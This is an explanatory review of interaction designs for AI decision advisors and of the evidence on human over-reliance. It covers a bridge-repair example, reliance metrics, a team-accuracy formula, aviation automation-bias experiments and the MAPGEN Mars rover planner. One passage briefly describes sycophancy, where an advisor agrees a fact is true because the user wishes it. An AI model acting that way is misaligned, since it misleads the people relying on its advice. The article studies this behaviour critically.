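# AI advisors that take human guidance: interaction designs and the evidence on deference

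## What it means for an AI advisor to take guidance

An AI advisor is a system that informs or proposes a decision while a person holds the formal authority to make it. Doctors, pilots, military planners and court staff work with such systems, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job. The systems differ in how much they let the person shape their work. Some return a finished answer. Others take guidance, which here means anything the person gives the advisor for that purpose, including goals, priorities, constraints, facts, corrections and vetoes.

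Suppose a county engineer has money to repair three of twelve bridges this year. One advisor reads the inspection records and traffic counts and recommends bridges 4, 7 and 11. She can accept or reject the list. This is an answer-first design, and a rejection leaves her roughly where she started. A different advisor first asks whether the ranking should favor the bridges that carry the most cars or those whose closure would send ambulances on the longest detour. She chooses the ambulance routes and adds that no bridge on the grain route may close in September. The advisor replaces bridge 4 with bridge 9 and shows how many drivers would be worse off. She then objects that a crew resurfaced bridge 7 last spring. The advisor finds no such repair in the records, so it asks for the work order before taking the bridge off the list.

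The advisor that asks questions is a mixed-initiative system, in which either the person or the machine can start the next step, ask a question or take over part of the task. It also lets the engineer steer, which means that her input changes the outcome in the way she intends, on matters she cares about. Not every mixed-initiative system allows steering. An advisor could ask her ten questions about the layout of the report without using her answers to change the list of bridges. With either advisor, she could still sign whatever list comes up because the computer produced it. This is deference, which means adopting the system's output because it comes from the system, without judging it on its merits.

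The engineer could instead choose her three bridges first and submit them to a critic, a system that comments on a plan or diagnosis the person has already made. Or the software could withhold its list until she had entered her own or waited a minute. Researchers call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they can accept advice. In military planning, the discussion is usually about a course of action, a candidate plan that sets out who does what, when and with which means.

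### Ends and facts

When the engineer chooses ambulances over traffic, she is giving guidance about what the repairs should achieve, and no inspection record could prove her wrong. Her remark about bridge 7 is a claim of fact. She may know of a repair that never reached the database, or she may be thinking of another bridge. An advisor should follow her choice on the ambulances, within the law and the limits of her office. It should weigh her remark about the bridge like any other evidence, and more heavily if she watched the crew do the repair.

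*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on human oversight of AI systems, supports both parts of this rule. The researchers argue that judgments about whether a system's behavior matches human intentions need human grounding, especially in unfamiliar situations where the AI cannot reliably determine what people want. People had much less to offer on questions with a known answer. The researchers gave 952 test questions, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception, to lay volunteers and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that newer systems far outperform. The volunteers' majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time, and the model's answer was right 68.9 percent of the time. If the model had deferred to the volunteers' majority answer whenever they disagreed, its accuracy would have fallen by 19 percentage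 points.

An advisor can confuse facts with ends in two ways. It may treat a fact as an end and agree that bridge 7 is sound because the engineer would like it to be. This is sycophancy, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists among the traits of language models that discourage critical evaluation. The advisor may also treat an end as a fact and "correct" the engineer's preference for ambulances because most counties rank by traffic.

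Much real guidance contains some of each. The constraint "No closures in September" rests on a belief about when the harvest moves. If the harvest has shifted to August, following the instruction literally defeats its purpose. The advisor should probably keep the constraint, point out that the premise looks wrong, and let her change it. Ends are also less independent of the advisor than the rule suggests. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, a language model influences people through framing and wording over many turns as well as through explicit suggestions, so a person may adopt a priority that came from the conversation itself.

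### Automation bias and how experimenters measure reliance

Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring algorithms, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which the output becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads people to follow wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error).

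Research on the bias began in aviation, and there are now many examples from medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants wrote prescriptions with software that raised alerts about dangerous orders. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8 percent when the software was correct and rose by 86.6 percent when it was incorrect. Part of that rise came from participants obeying false alerts. The rest came when the software failed to raise an alert, and participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than people who had no software. This second finding is more troubling for anyone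 designing an advisor, because even a careful user had no bad advice on the screen to question.

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behavior, while trust is a feeling. Over-reliance also differs from deference, which concerns a person's reason for accepting advice. Someone who defers to a system that happens to be correct has not over-relied on it.

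To measure reliance, experimenters usually have a person answer a question alone, then show the AI's advice, then ask for a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative results into four outcomes:

| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance |
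| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

When a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, the experimenter can't tell whether the person relied on the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore looks only at disagreements. It measures over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people switch to, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they reject. For numerical estimates, researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's.

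Measuring people's reliance on AI advice takes two scores, because a single rate of agreement doesn't show whether they followed the right advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7 percent of cases and people who follow it in 66.7 percent of cases. They score 100 percent if they follow all the right advice and correct all the rest, but 33.3 percent if they follow all the wrong advice and override half of the right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

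These measures miss omission errors like those in prescribing, where there is no advice to accept or reject. They also assume a single moment of decision and a known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation with a chatbot often has neither: a person may take the general direction of a reply, doubt one of its facts and reword the rest. They propose measuring whether the person achieved their goal.

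### When checking stops adding accuracy

Team accuracy is how often the final decision of person and system together is right. Where a person reviews every piece of advice, three numbers determine it. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the share of its right advice that survives review, and *c* the share of its wrong advice that the person corrects. Then

T = a·h + (1 − a)·c

The product *a·h* is the share of cases in which the advice was right and the reviewer kept it, and (1 − *a*)·*c* is the share in which the advice was wrong and the reviewer corrected it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reaches an equivalent expression through signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Advice counts as corrected only if the reviewer ends up with the right answer, so replacing one wrong answer with another adds nothing to *c*.

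Review helps only if T is greater than *a*. Out of all decisions, the reviewer repairs a share (1 − *a*)·*c* and spoils a share *a*·(1 − *h*). Repairs outnumber spoiled answers when

c/(1 − h) > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. The left-hand side compares how readily the reviewer fixes bad advice with how readily they ruin good advice.

A reviewer who leaves 95 percent of right answers alone and corrects half of the wrong ones has *h* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.5, so the left-hand side is 10. With an AI at *a* = 0.80, the odds are 4. Over a thousand decisions, the reviewer corrects 100 errors and makes 40 right answers wrong, which raises accuracy to 0.86. With an AI at *a* = 0.98, the odds are 49. The same reviewer then corrects 10 of the AI's 20 errors but makes 49 right answers wrong, so the team's accuracy is 0.941, lower than the AI's alone.

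The reviewer is equally good in both cases. Review starts to lower accuracy when the AI's own accuracy exceeds about 0.91, and catching more errors raises that threshold only a little. A reviewer who caught every error but still changed one right answer in twenty to a wrong one would reduce the accuracy of any AI above about 0.952.

The formula simplifies by treating *h* and *c* as constant, but people who learn that a system is nearly always right may well stop checking its answers, which would raise *h* and lower *c*. It also counts every error the same. If each of the ten repaired errors would have killed a patient and each of the 49 spoiled answers led only to a phone call, review is worth having even at an accuracy of 0.941.

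Reviewers in studies often do worse than the one in the example. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. People adopted right advice that contradicted their own judgment in only 34 percent of cases, and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in 80 percent. If we assume that people kept their answers whenever they already agreed with the AI, these averages imply an *h* of about 0.82, a *c* of about 0.45 and a team accuracy of about 0.74, slightly below the AI alone. By the same arithmetic, most of the avoidable loss came from under-reliance, since rejecting right advice lowered accuracy by around fourteen points and giving up a right answer for a wrong one lowered it by fewer than three.

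Findings in the wider literature are similar, with exceptions. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the combination beat both in only 30 percent of cases. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify AI agents for business use, concludes that a company should either measure how often human review succeeds or disclose that it is assuming a figure.

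One exception comes from the courts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked cases against the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than either unassisted reviewers or the assistant alone, and they caught most of its mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly. People alone answered little more than a third correctly, and even choosing the best AI on the team for each question would have yielded only about three quarters. However, a randomly chosen AI in that study was right only a little over half the time, which left many errors to correct.

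People can review only the cases in which the AI is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), sending low-confidence ratings to people produced better results than using the AI's ratings alone. When Xu and colleagues tried this on their broader set of questions, it scored 69.3 percent against the model's 68.9, a gain their study could not distinguish from chance. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of items. The model's confidence was a poor predictor of which items those were, and on the deception questions it did not predict them at all. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped them significantly, by 17.4 points, when the model was right, but not when it was wrong.

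Ibrahim and colleagues argue that better AI does not simply remove the problem, because errors become harder to detect as systems improve and their output grows more convincing. They add that people should keep oversight for legal and social reasons in any case. The point about detection is fair, but it implies a lower *c* in the formula, which makes reviewing answers look even worse. That leaves open what people should steer when checking answers no longer adds accuracy.

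The formula takes the right answer as given, which suggests looking at how people decide what counts as right. In the bridge example, there is no right list until somebody decides whether to prioritize ambulances or traffic. An AI that is 98 percent accurate at ranking by traffic is of little use to a county that cares about ambulances. People have to give this guidance about ends before *a* can have a value, but they may not give it well, and a system may not act on it.

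### Where the idea of shared initiative came from

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) described a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. Licklider had logged his working time in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think, through tasks such as finding data, converting units and plotting graphs. He also noted that people gave computers step-by-step instructions but gave each other goals. He wanted computers that could take a goal, as language models now routinely do.

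Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and thought the partnership might be useful for anywhere from 10 to 500 years before then. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", which leaves open why people should set them. If it is because people are better at setting goals, that reason could stop applying as machines improve, but if it is because the goals belong to people, the reason still applies however capable machines become.

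A decade later, Carbonell (1970), in *AI in CAI*, presented a working example of shared initiative called SCHOLAR. Earlier teaching programs had followed a script, but SCHOLAR taught geography through a dialogue in which both the program and the student could ask and answer questions. Collins (1974), in *Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction*, prints a session in which SCHOLAR asks a high-school student for the capital of Chile and the student responds by asking for some Chilean cities. The program lists eight, starting with Santiago, and tells the student to answer the original question or ask a new one, and the student answers Santiago.

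Collins ran three small experiments with SCHOLAR and found that the freedom to ask questions contributed only a little to what students learned. Most of the benefit came from going over the material a second time in greater depth. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. In that experiment, 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles with an AI that moved pieces either when they pressed a button or after they had been idle for a time they had chosen. Participants thought better of the AI with the timer, but their performance was about the same. After SCHOLAR, Eric Horvitz proposed a rule for deciding when a machine should take the initiative at all, which is discussed with the LookOut case.

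### Three tests for each case

The cases that follow come from very different kinds of work, and three tests make them comparable.

One way AI advisors differ is in what the person can change. A veto over a single proposal changes little, a constraint that the planner must respect changes more, and a new goal can change everything that follows. Guidance is judged here by its results, so a control that doesn't change the outcome counts for little, however prominent it is on the screen.

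Another question is whether people notice the advisor's errors. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because an inattentive user can still score well by following a good advisor. Answering it requires cases in which the advice was wrong or the system was silent when it should not have been, along with a record of what people did next.

The last is how much accuracy the design loses and how much time or staff it needs. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. The arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. Neither person could tell the AI what the decision was for.

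## Flight planning and icing: the same advice given to pilots in different forms

A pilot who meets thunderstorms on the planned route can usually go around them in several ways, which differ in fuel use, time and comfort. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, used this problem to compare three ways of dividing the work between a pilot and a computer. They randomly assigned 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to three versions of a planning tool, ten to each. Every pilot replanned the same four flights.

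All three versions displayed the route on a map, with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and calculated fuel use and arrival time. In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on navigation points. In the constraints version, they could also set the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept, or change the destination, and the computer would find the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had all of these tools and also displayed a proposed route as soon as the flight appeared on the screen. The computer found that route by allowing no turbulence or precipitation.

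### A route between two storms

The researchers included one flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because they knew the computer would handle it badly. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it automatically proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. A western route was more reasonable. One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, as did three with the constraints version and four with the automatic one.

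| Flight | Choice counted | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | The computer's route, which was sound | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | North of the storm, the faster side | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | The poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of the storm, shorter but riskier | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

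Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots in one group of ten and one in another. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about three times in ten, so the San Antonio result is weak evidence by itself.

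The Portland flight is much better evidence that the form of the tool changes what pilots choose, since chance would produce differences like those less than once in 200 times. Most of the sketching pilots took a wider detour than the computer's. Layton and colleagues attributed this to pilots having to build the route one leg at a time. When they reached the point where they could turn toward the destination, they zoomed in and saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Of the 20 pilots who could get a finished route from the computer, 18 looked at it on the national map and concluded that it was fine.

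The pilots who accepted the poor route to San Antonio were still thinking about the problem, however. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group. Several of them generated the western route, saw that moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of it, and ruled it out for that reason alone. They then accepted the computer's proposal without asking how reliable the forecast was for the gap between the storms. One of these pilots admitted afterward that he preferred the western route.

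Sketching didn't fully protect pilots either. The one sketching pilot who flew east chose that route without any suggestion, picking each next point separately and never comparing the two sides of the storm. Sketching also led some pilots to use more fuel. On the Joliet flight, four of the ten sketching pilots went south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. On the San Antonio flight, another sketching pilot took a detour that burned 24 percent more fuel than the western route.

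Pilots could change the computer's proposed route by changing the constraints. On the San Antonio flight, allowing light turbulence and light precipitation was enough to move the route from east to west. Allowing neither sounds safest, but it produced the more dangerous eastern route. Pilots who distrusted the forecast had no way to tell the computer so.

The New Orleans flight had a similar gap, this time over goals. The southern route used about 2 percent more fuel and took three minutes longer, but it kept the aircraft farther from a storm drifting northeast. A third of the pilots thought this was worth it. Layton and colleagues concluded that nobody could say objectively who was right. The tool had no setting for how much room to leave around a storm, so pilots who wanted more had to draw the route themselves.

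It seems to have made little difference whether pilots asked the computer for a route or received one unprompted. On the Portland flight, both groups accepted the route equally often, and on the San Antonio flight they differed by a single pilot. The larger difference was between pilots who built a route and pilots who judged one. Timing may also matter. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers and concluded that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation affects both how they read the situation and how they compare the alternatives.

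Kwon reports in the magazine *Aerospace America* that some dispatchers now plan routes with AI software. A current system could include forecast uncertainty in its calculations and so avoid the specific flaw in the 1994 tool. It might still leave out something else that a pilot knows.

### Missed events and wrong prompts

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who introduced the term automation bias, studied a simpler kind of help. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task alone with people who had a computer to monitor the instruments and recommend actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, describes the task. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Over eight trials there were 100 events that required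 them to press a button, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong prompt on six others. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was imperfect and that the instruments were always correct. Even so, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

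The aid still raised the total score, with students responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events when they had it and 83.7 when they did not. If we count both silence and wrong prompts as errors, the aid was right on 88 events. Students followed about 94 percent of its correct prompts (*h*) and corrected 47 percent of its errors (*c*), which gives a team accuracy of 0.887 under the formula given earlier. A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' own judgment added less than one point.

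People without the aid outperformed those who had it on the events where the aid failed, but not on the task as a whole. Accounts of the experiment have tended to report only the first of these findings. Skitka and colleagues wrote that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the result as grounds for alarm about cockpit design.

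Skitka's next experiment tested several remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every prompt. Telling students that they must check the prompts had no reliable effect. Students who were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed fewer wrong prompts, 2.6 of six compared with 3.8 under the ordinary instructions, but they missed just as many events that came with no prompt.

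Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers worked with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays in place of most dials. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this emerged only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing cues they had expected, so pilots' own accounts of what they checked may be unreliable.

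In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Experimenters may have had less success with professional pilots because pilots already answer for what they do in the cockpit. If so, added accountability would help most among people who are currently the least accountable.

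### Showing the ice or giving the instruction

Students in Skitka's experiments got instructions from the aid on what to press. An aid can instead show the problem and leave the response to the user. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared these two kinds of help in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), for aircraft that picked up ice during an approach to landing. A status display shows the pilot the condition of the aircraft, and a command display shows the action to take.

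Both displays drew on a "smart icing system", an idea that Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) were developing. They describe it as using the entire aircraft as an ice sensor, by measuring in real time how ice affects performance and control. Such a system can be wrong about what it has detected, which is serious here because ice can cause either the wing or the tail to stall, and the two stalls call for opposite movements of the control column.

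Sarter and Schroeder assigned nine pilots to each display and another nine to fly without an aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those who had no aid. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display and when pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing.

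A likely explanation is that the status display left the pilot to decide how to respond. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail may notice, while deciding, that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with an iced tail. A pilot who has only the instruction must work out what condition would justify it, with little time before landing. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for high-risk work unless the aid can be assumed to be perfectly reliable. Status displays still carry risk, because pilots were also misled by wrong descriptions of the aircraft.

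The experiment gives stronger evidence about the effect of the information's accuracy than about the effect of the display. Every pilot with an aid saw both accurate and inaccurate information, so the researchers could compare the same people under both conditions. To compare displays, they used different groups of nine pilots.

### Attention and the search for alternatives

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to explain such findings mainly in terms of attention. When several tasks compete for a person's attention, the one a machine is already handling is the easiest to neglect. The review found that this complacency affected experts as well as novices and that simple practice did not overcome it.

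This explanation fits Skitka's students, who had to operate a joystick while the aid monitored the gauges, though the fit is imperfect. If the students had moved their attention to the joystick, they would probably have tracked the target better than students without the aid, but there was no significant difference.

Attention explains less about the flight planners. They had no competing task, and on the San Antonio flight the automatic group consulted the radar, winds and jet routes about as often as the sketching group and explored more alternatives. Their mistake seems to have been in how they compared the routes. With a proposal already on the screen, they treated a fault in the western route as a reason to fly the eastern one, without having to justify flying between two storms.

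In 1994, Layton and colleagues called "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide design. Alberdi (2009) makes the same complaint in a review of automation bias, arguing that the term hides several mechanisms and leads organizations toward training and new procedures, which address only some of them. For example, if pilots neglect the instruments because they are busy, a designer might reduce their other work or add a second alarm, but neither change would help a pilot who looks at everything and then accepts the default. For that problem, Layton and colleagues suggested displaying the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to choose between them. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and overlook a better one.

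In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to test whether the harm grows as automation takes over more of a task. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it left people less aware of the system's state and less able to cope when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analyzing information to selecting actions.

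The icing study fits this pattern, because the same boundary separates a status display from a command display. The Portland flight fits it too, because pilots behaved very differently once the computer could produce a route. The constraints version belongs with the automatic one, because pilots who had set the limits themselves still examined the resulting route much less closely than pilots who had drawn their own.

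Designers sometimes have good reason to build a system that recommends actions instead of only giving information. The meta-analysis found gains in routine work, and Skitka's students did better overall with an aid that recommended actions. The choice depends on how often the system will fail and how much harm each failure does. On an airliner, even a rare failure can do enough harm to outweigh a great deal of saved fuel.

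### Helping before the diversion

Zelun Tony Zhang has recently studied how to keep some of these gains without starting from a recommendation. The studies concern diversions, in which pilots must choose another airport because of a medical emergency, a technical fault or bad weather. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes discussions with eight professional pilots about two mock-ups, first published in 2023. One ranked the nearby airports and recommended up to three. The other showed hints about possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, before anything had gone wrong, without recommending any.

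The pilots said they prepare for diversions long before they need one, by monitoring conditions during normal flight and making sure they always have a valid plan B. A system that only starts helping in an emergency misses most of that work. The pilots would not trust an AI blindly, but they also did not want to judge whether each recommendation was correct, which they thought would burden them more than it helped. This is a problem for any design whose safety depends on such checks.

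Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, then tested the idea with 32 professional pilots in three simulated diversions. They built four versions of a diversion tool. One gave recommendations once an emergency began, one gave continuous hints, and one gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. The baseline showed the same airports and data without any AI. Pilots could edit the criteria behind the recommendations, such as how much fuel should remain on arrival.

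In the third scenario, Hanover looked like the best airport by the AI's criteria, but the AI did not account for its heavy traffic. Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with the recommendation version than with the baseline. Pilots who had continuous hints were more likely to think of the traffic and go elsewhere, even when recommendations followed the hints, but they still chose Hanover more often than pilots with no AI. Zhang attributes part of this to the break between normal flight and the emergency, after which some pilots set aside their own reasoning and started from the output on the screen.

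The researchers had expected continuous hints to reduce over-reliance but make decisions slower. But pilots given only recommendations decided no faster than pilots given only hints, because they spent the time they saved reviewing the recommendation. Pilots given both decided faster in one of the three scenarios. They already had a plan when they saw the recommendation, which confirmed it.

This is encouraging for designs that help earlier, but the groups were small (32 pilots across four versions), and each pilot used the tool for only three diversions. Habits might change with longer use. In a separate experiment that Zhang reports, 47 people identified professions from short biographies with an AI's help, and their over-reliance grew over 50 tasks, even among those who did five tasks at a time with breaks of at least an hour. Zhang expects people to stay more engaged when the AI supports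 their own reasoning, but that experiment tested only recommendations.

The pilots disagreed about the recommendations, but they all liked the hints. Many praised even the baseline version because it already collected information from several sources into a single table, which is the hard part of a diversion. They also asked for more control over what the system showed them, such as being able to pin, add or hide airports. Another request was an extra column for unusual cases, which they might have used to note the traffic at Hanover.

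## Mars rover planning: people set the constraints and the machine fills in the plan

In January 2004 NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on opposite sides of Mars. Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to drive a rover with a joystick, so staff on Earth planned each rover's whole next day during the Martian night. They used MAPGEN, a mixed-initiative planner that Ai-Chang and colleagues (2004) describe as the first AI-based system to control a space platform on another planet's surface.

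Rover staff could ask MAPGEN for a complete plan, ask for part of one, or build the plan themselves while the software enforced the rules. In the flight-planning experiment, by contrast, pilots with the automatic version received a route whether or not they wanted one.

### From wish list to plan

Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe the daily routine in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*. The ground team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose the next day's work and prepare the commands. Scientists asked for more observations than the rover had energy, time or data storage for. The mission encouraged this because early resource estimates were rough, and a short list might have left the rover idle. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner turned the list into a timed plan and defended it at a meeting of scientists and engineers.

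The scientists set priorities among their requests and could add timing constraints, such as requiring three images of the atmosphere to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart. The first version of MAPGEN covered only flight and mission rules, such as the one against moving the arm while driving. Kanna Rajan, who led the project, told the magazine siliconindia that the team added a constraint editor because the scientists needed a way to record their intent.

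MAPGEN combined the constraints with the rules and calculated the earliest and latest time at which each activity could start. This is called propagation, because fixing one activity's start time narrows the range for every activity tied to it. Requested activities stayed in a "hopper" until the operator told the planner to place all of them, a selected few, or a single one near a chosen time. The planner never prompted the operator for help. If finding a place for an activity took more effort than its priority allowed, the planner left it out. The operator could then drag activities along the timeline, and the planner would shift the others as little as possible.

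### Three activities and one power limit

Suppose a rover can work from 10:00 to 15:00 and draw at most 50 watts. A panorama takes 90 minutes at 30 watts, a spectrometer reading takes 60 minutes at 30 watts, and a sky image takes 10 minutes at 15 watts. The scientists require the sky image to start within the half hour after the reading ends. The panorama and the reading would draw 60 watts together, so they cannot overlap, but the sky image can run alongside the panorama.

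The power limit does not determine whether the panorama or the reading goes first, so the planner has to pick an order. Suppose it starts the panorama at 10:00, the reading at 11:30 and the sky image at 12:30. This plan has some slack, because to finish by 15:00 the panorama must start by 12:20, the reading by 13:50 and the sky image by 14:50.

The operator drags the panorama to 11:00, when the light is better, and the planner moves the other two activities back by an hour. If the operator then tries to drag the panorama to 13:00, it stops at 12:20, because the planner keeps to the order it picked. MAPGEN also had a "super-move", which suspended such choices until the move was complete. With a super-move, the panorama can go to 13:00. The reading then shifts to 12:00, ahead of the panorama, and the sky image stays where it is.

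| Activity | First plan | Panorama dragged to 11:00 | Super-move to 13:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panorama (90 min) | 10:00 | 11:00 | 13:00 |
| Spectrometer reading (60 min) | 11:30 | 12:30 | 12:00 |
| Sky image (10 min) | 12:30 | 13:30 | 13:30 |

Scientists could specify in MAPGEN that a reading had to fall between 10:00 and 15:00, but they had no proper way to specify that they preferred noon to 14:00. The reading in this plan ended up at noon, but if the scientists wanted it as close to noon as possible, that was luck. Bresina and colleagues count this limitation among the system's main shortcomings.

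### Why operators rarely asked for a whole plan

The command to plan everything produced plans with close to the largest possible number of observations, the measure it was built to maximize, but operators rarely used it. The plans had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting, and they often did poorly on preferences that nobody had encoded.

Operators usually selected a few requests, had the planner fit them in, looked at the result and selected a few more. According to Bresina and colleagues, repeating these steps produced a plan much like the fully automatic one, but the operators had seen how it was built and adjusted it along the way. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment if time ran out.

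The approval meeting probably explains much of this. In the aviation experiments, making people accountable had mixed effects on automation bias. Rover operators had a more specific duty to explain the plan to the people whose requests it included or left out, which gave them a good reason to avoid plans they couldn't understand. However, the evidence is the developers' own observation, and they don't report how often operators used each command or how often a flawed plan got through.

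Even operators who built plans in small steps could get stuck. When an activity would not fit, MAPGEN could display a "nogood", a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold together. Operators found these sets useful while editing constraints, but during planning a set could contain hundreds of items, and only the developers used them, for debugging. The sets were long partly because they mixed the scientists' constraints with ordering choices the planner had made. In the example, none of the scientists' constraints prevents the panorama from starting after 12:20. The developers later found ways to shorten the explanations about tenfold, but that could still leave dozens of items for an operator to read under time pressure.

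Operators also wanted to freeze part of a plan while the planner changed the rest, and to break a rule temporarily while they worked something out, but MAPGEN allowed neither.

### Five years of use, and the claimed gain in science

*A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) describes how the routine had changed after five years. The team now started from a "skeleton plan" in an Excel spreadsheet, which set aside blocks of time for work such as remote sensing and added up the energy. Making one often took less than 15 minutes. If scientists wanted a longer block, someone changed the number and checked whether there was enough energy. By the time the activities reached MAPGEN, the operator usually had little left to do except inspect the plan.

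At first, planning activities for a single Martian day took up to four hours. With skeleton plans, planning as many as three days often took less than 45 minutes. The speedup wasn't due to the spreadsheet alone, since the team needed months of experience to learn which patterns recurred. Still, the scientists gave much of their guidance as a few rough numbers early in the day, with no AI involved.

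The timing constraints also had a drawback. By 2009 staff mostly chained the science activities in sequence, which made small shifts easy but large ones difficult. Moving an observation to another day broke so many constraints that people rarely asked for it. Barrett and colleagues add that managers sometimes waive flight rules, for instance when a spacecraft is already in danger and breaking the rule would reduce the risk. Software that treats every rule as absolute is less useful then.

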